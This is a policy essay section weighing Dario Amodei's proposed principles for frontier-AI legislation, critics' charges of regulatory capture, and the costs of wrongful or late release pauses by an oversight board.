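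### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), which sets out five principles for US legislation on the most advanced models. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The last two principles would limit how quickly AI could improve itself and how quickly the whole industry could advance.

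The government could block both releases and internal training. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting a defined process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an interest in such a process, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June without publishing its criteria. The principle is still good, and the charter's rules on notice and written reasons serve the same purpose.

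Amodei suggests slowing self-improvement by making developers wait before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length of this wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses to cooperate could put everyone at risk. That is a fair reason to want a law, but it doesn't explain why 14 days is long enough for Anthropic in the meantime. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

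OpenAI published a similar call hours later. Its leaders said that developers should demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen replied that small models carry risks too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them.

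The staged plan supports Sacks's point about fixed costs. A start-up with 10,000 conversations a day would need about 36 days on average to detect a doubled rate of harm, even if it put half of those conversations on its new version. But the doubling would cause only one more serious harm every two days, so a regulator could reasonably exempt the start-up from the random stage. An exemption from tests for dangerous abilities is harder to defend, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous even with few users.

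Sacks seems to accept a narrower version. In October, he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks expects many start-ups to exceed that threshold eventually. A threshold based on what a model can do would address his concern better than a fixed amount of computing, though it is harder to measure.

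Other critics doubt that Anthropic should have much say in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Those two provisions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite.

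### Wrongful and late pauses

A pause can do harm if it withholds a better system. The old chatbot causes about 100 serious harms a day. A version that halved this rate would prevent 50 a day, so delaying it for four weeks would allow about 1,400 preventable harms. A version that doubled the rate would add 100 a day, so if the company released it to everyone at once and took two weeks to discover the problem, it would also cause about 1,400 additional harms.

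On these figures, the four-week random stage is worthwhile only if the harmful version is at least as likely as the helpful one. Going through all three early stages takes nine weeks and would result in about 3,150 harms, so it is worthwhile only if the harmful version is more than twice as likely as the helpful one. Putting every small update through the whole plan therefore makes little sense.

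False alarms are a smaller worry than these delays. The 5% limit applies to a new version exactly as safe as the old one. A version that halved the rate of harm would set off the alarm in only about 1 release in 10,000.

The case for the longer stages depends on very large or irreversible harms, which these averages leave out. When such harms are possible, pausing too late could do far more damage than any delay. But a board could use that argument to block every release, since nobody can prove that a disaster is impossible. It should have to point to a specific warning sign, such as a way around the safeguards that works repeatedly.

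The board should also pause as little of the system as possible. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's two models also cut off people using them to defend computer systems. Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. It restored access after training a filter to block the known way around its safeguards. A board with a detailed view of the system might have found a narrower measure, such as sending the affected kinds of request to a weaker model until the filter was ready.

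The record of past incidents seems to suggest that missing pauses are a bigger problem than mistaken ones. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 cases of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while most other kinds of harm mostly lacked the legal authority. But a collection of harmful incidents can't show how often a pause would have been wrong, because it leaves out the releases that went well.

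Board members would face a similar bias. People harmed by a late pause are easy to identify, but those whom a delayed version would have helped rarely know it. Members who feared blame might therefore pause too readily. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a badly designed review to one that leads surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. They recommend judging a decision by whether it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. The board could also publish an estimate of the benefits users lost because of each pause, alongside the harm it expected the pause to prevent.
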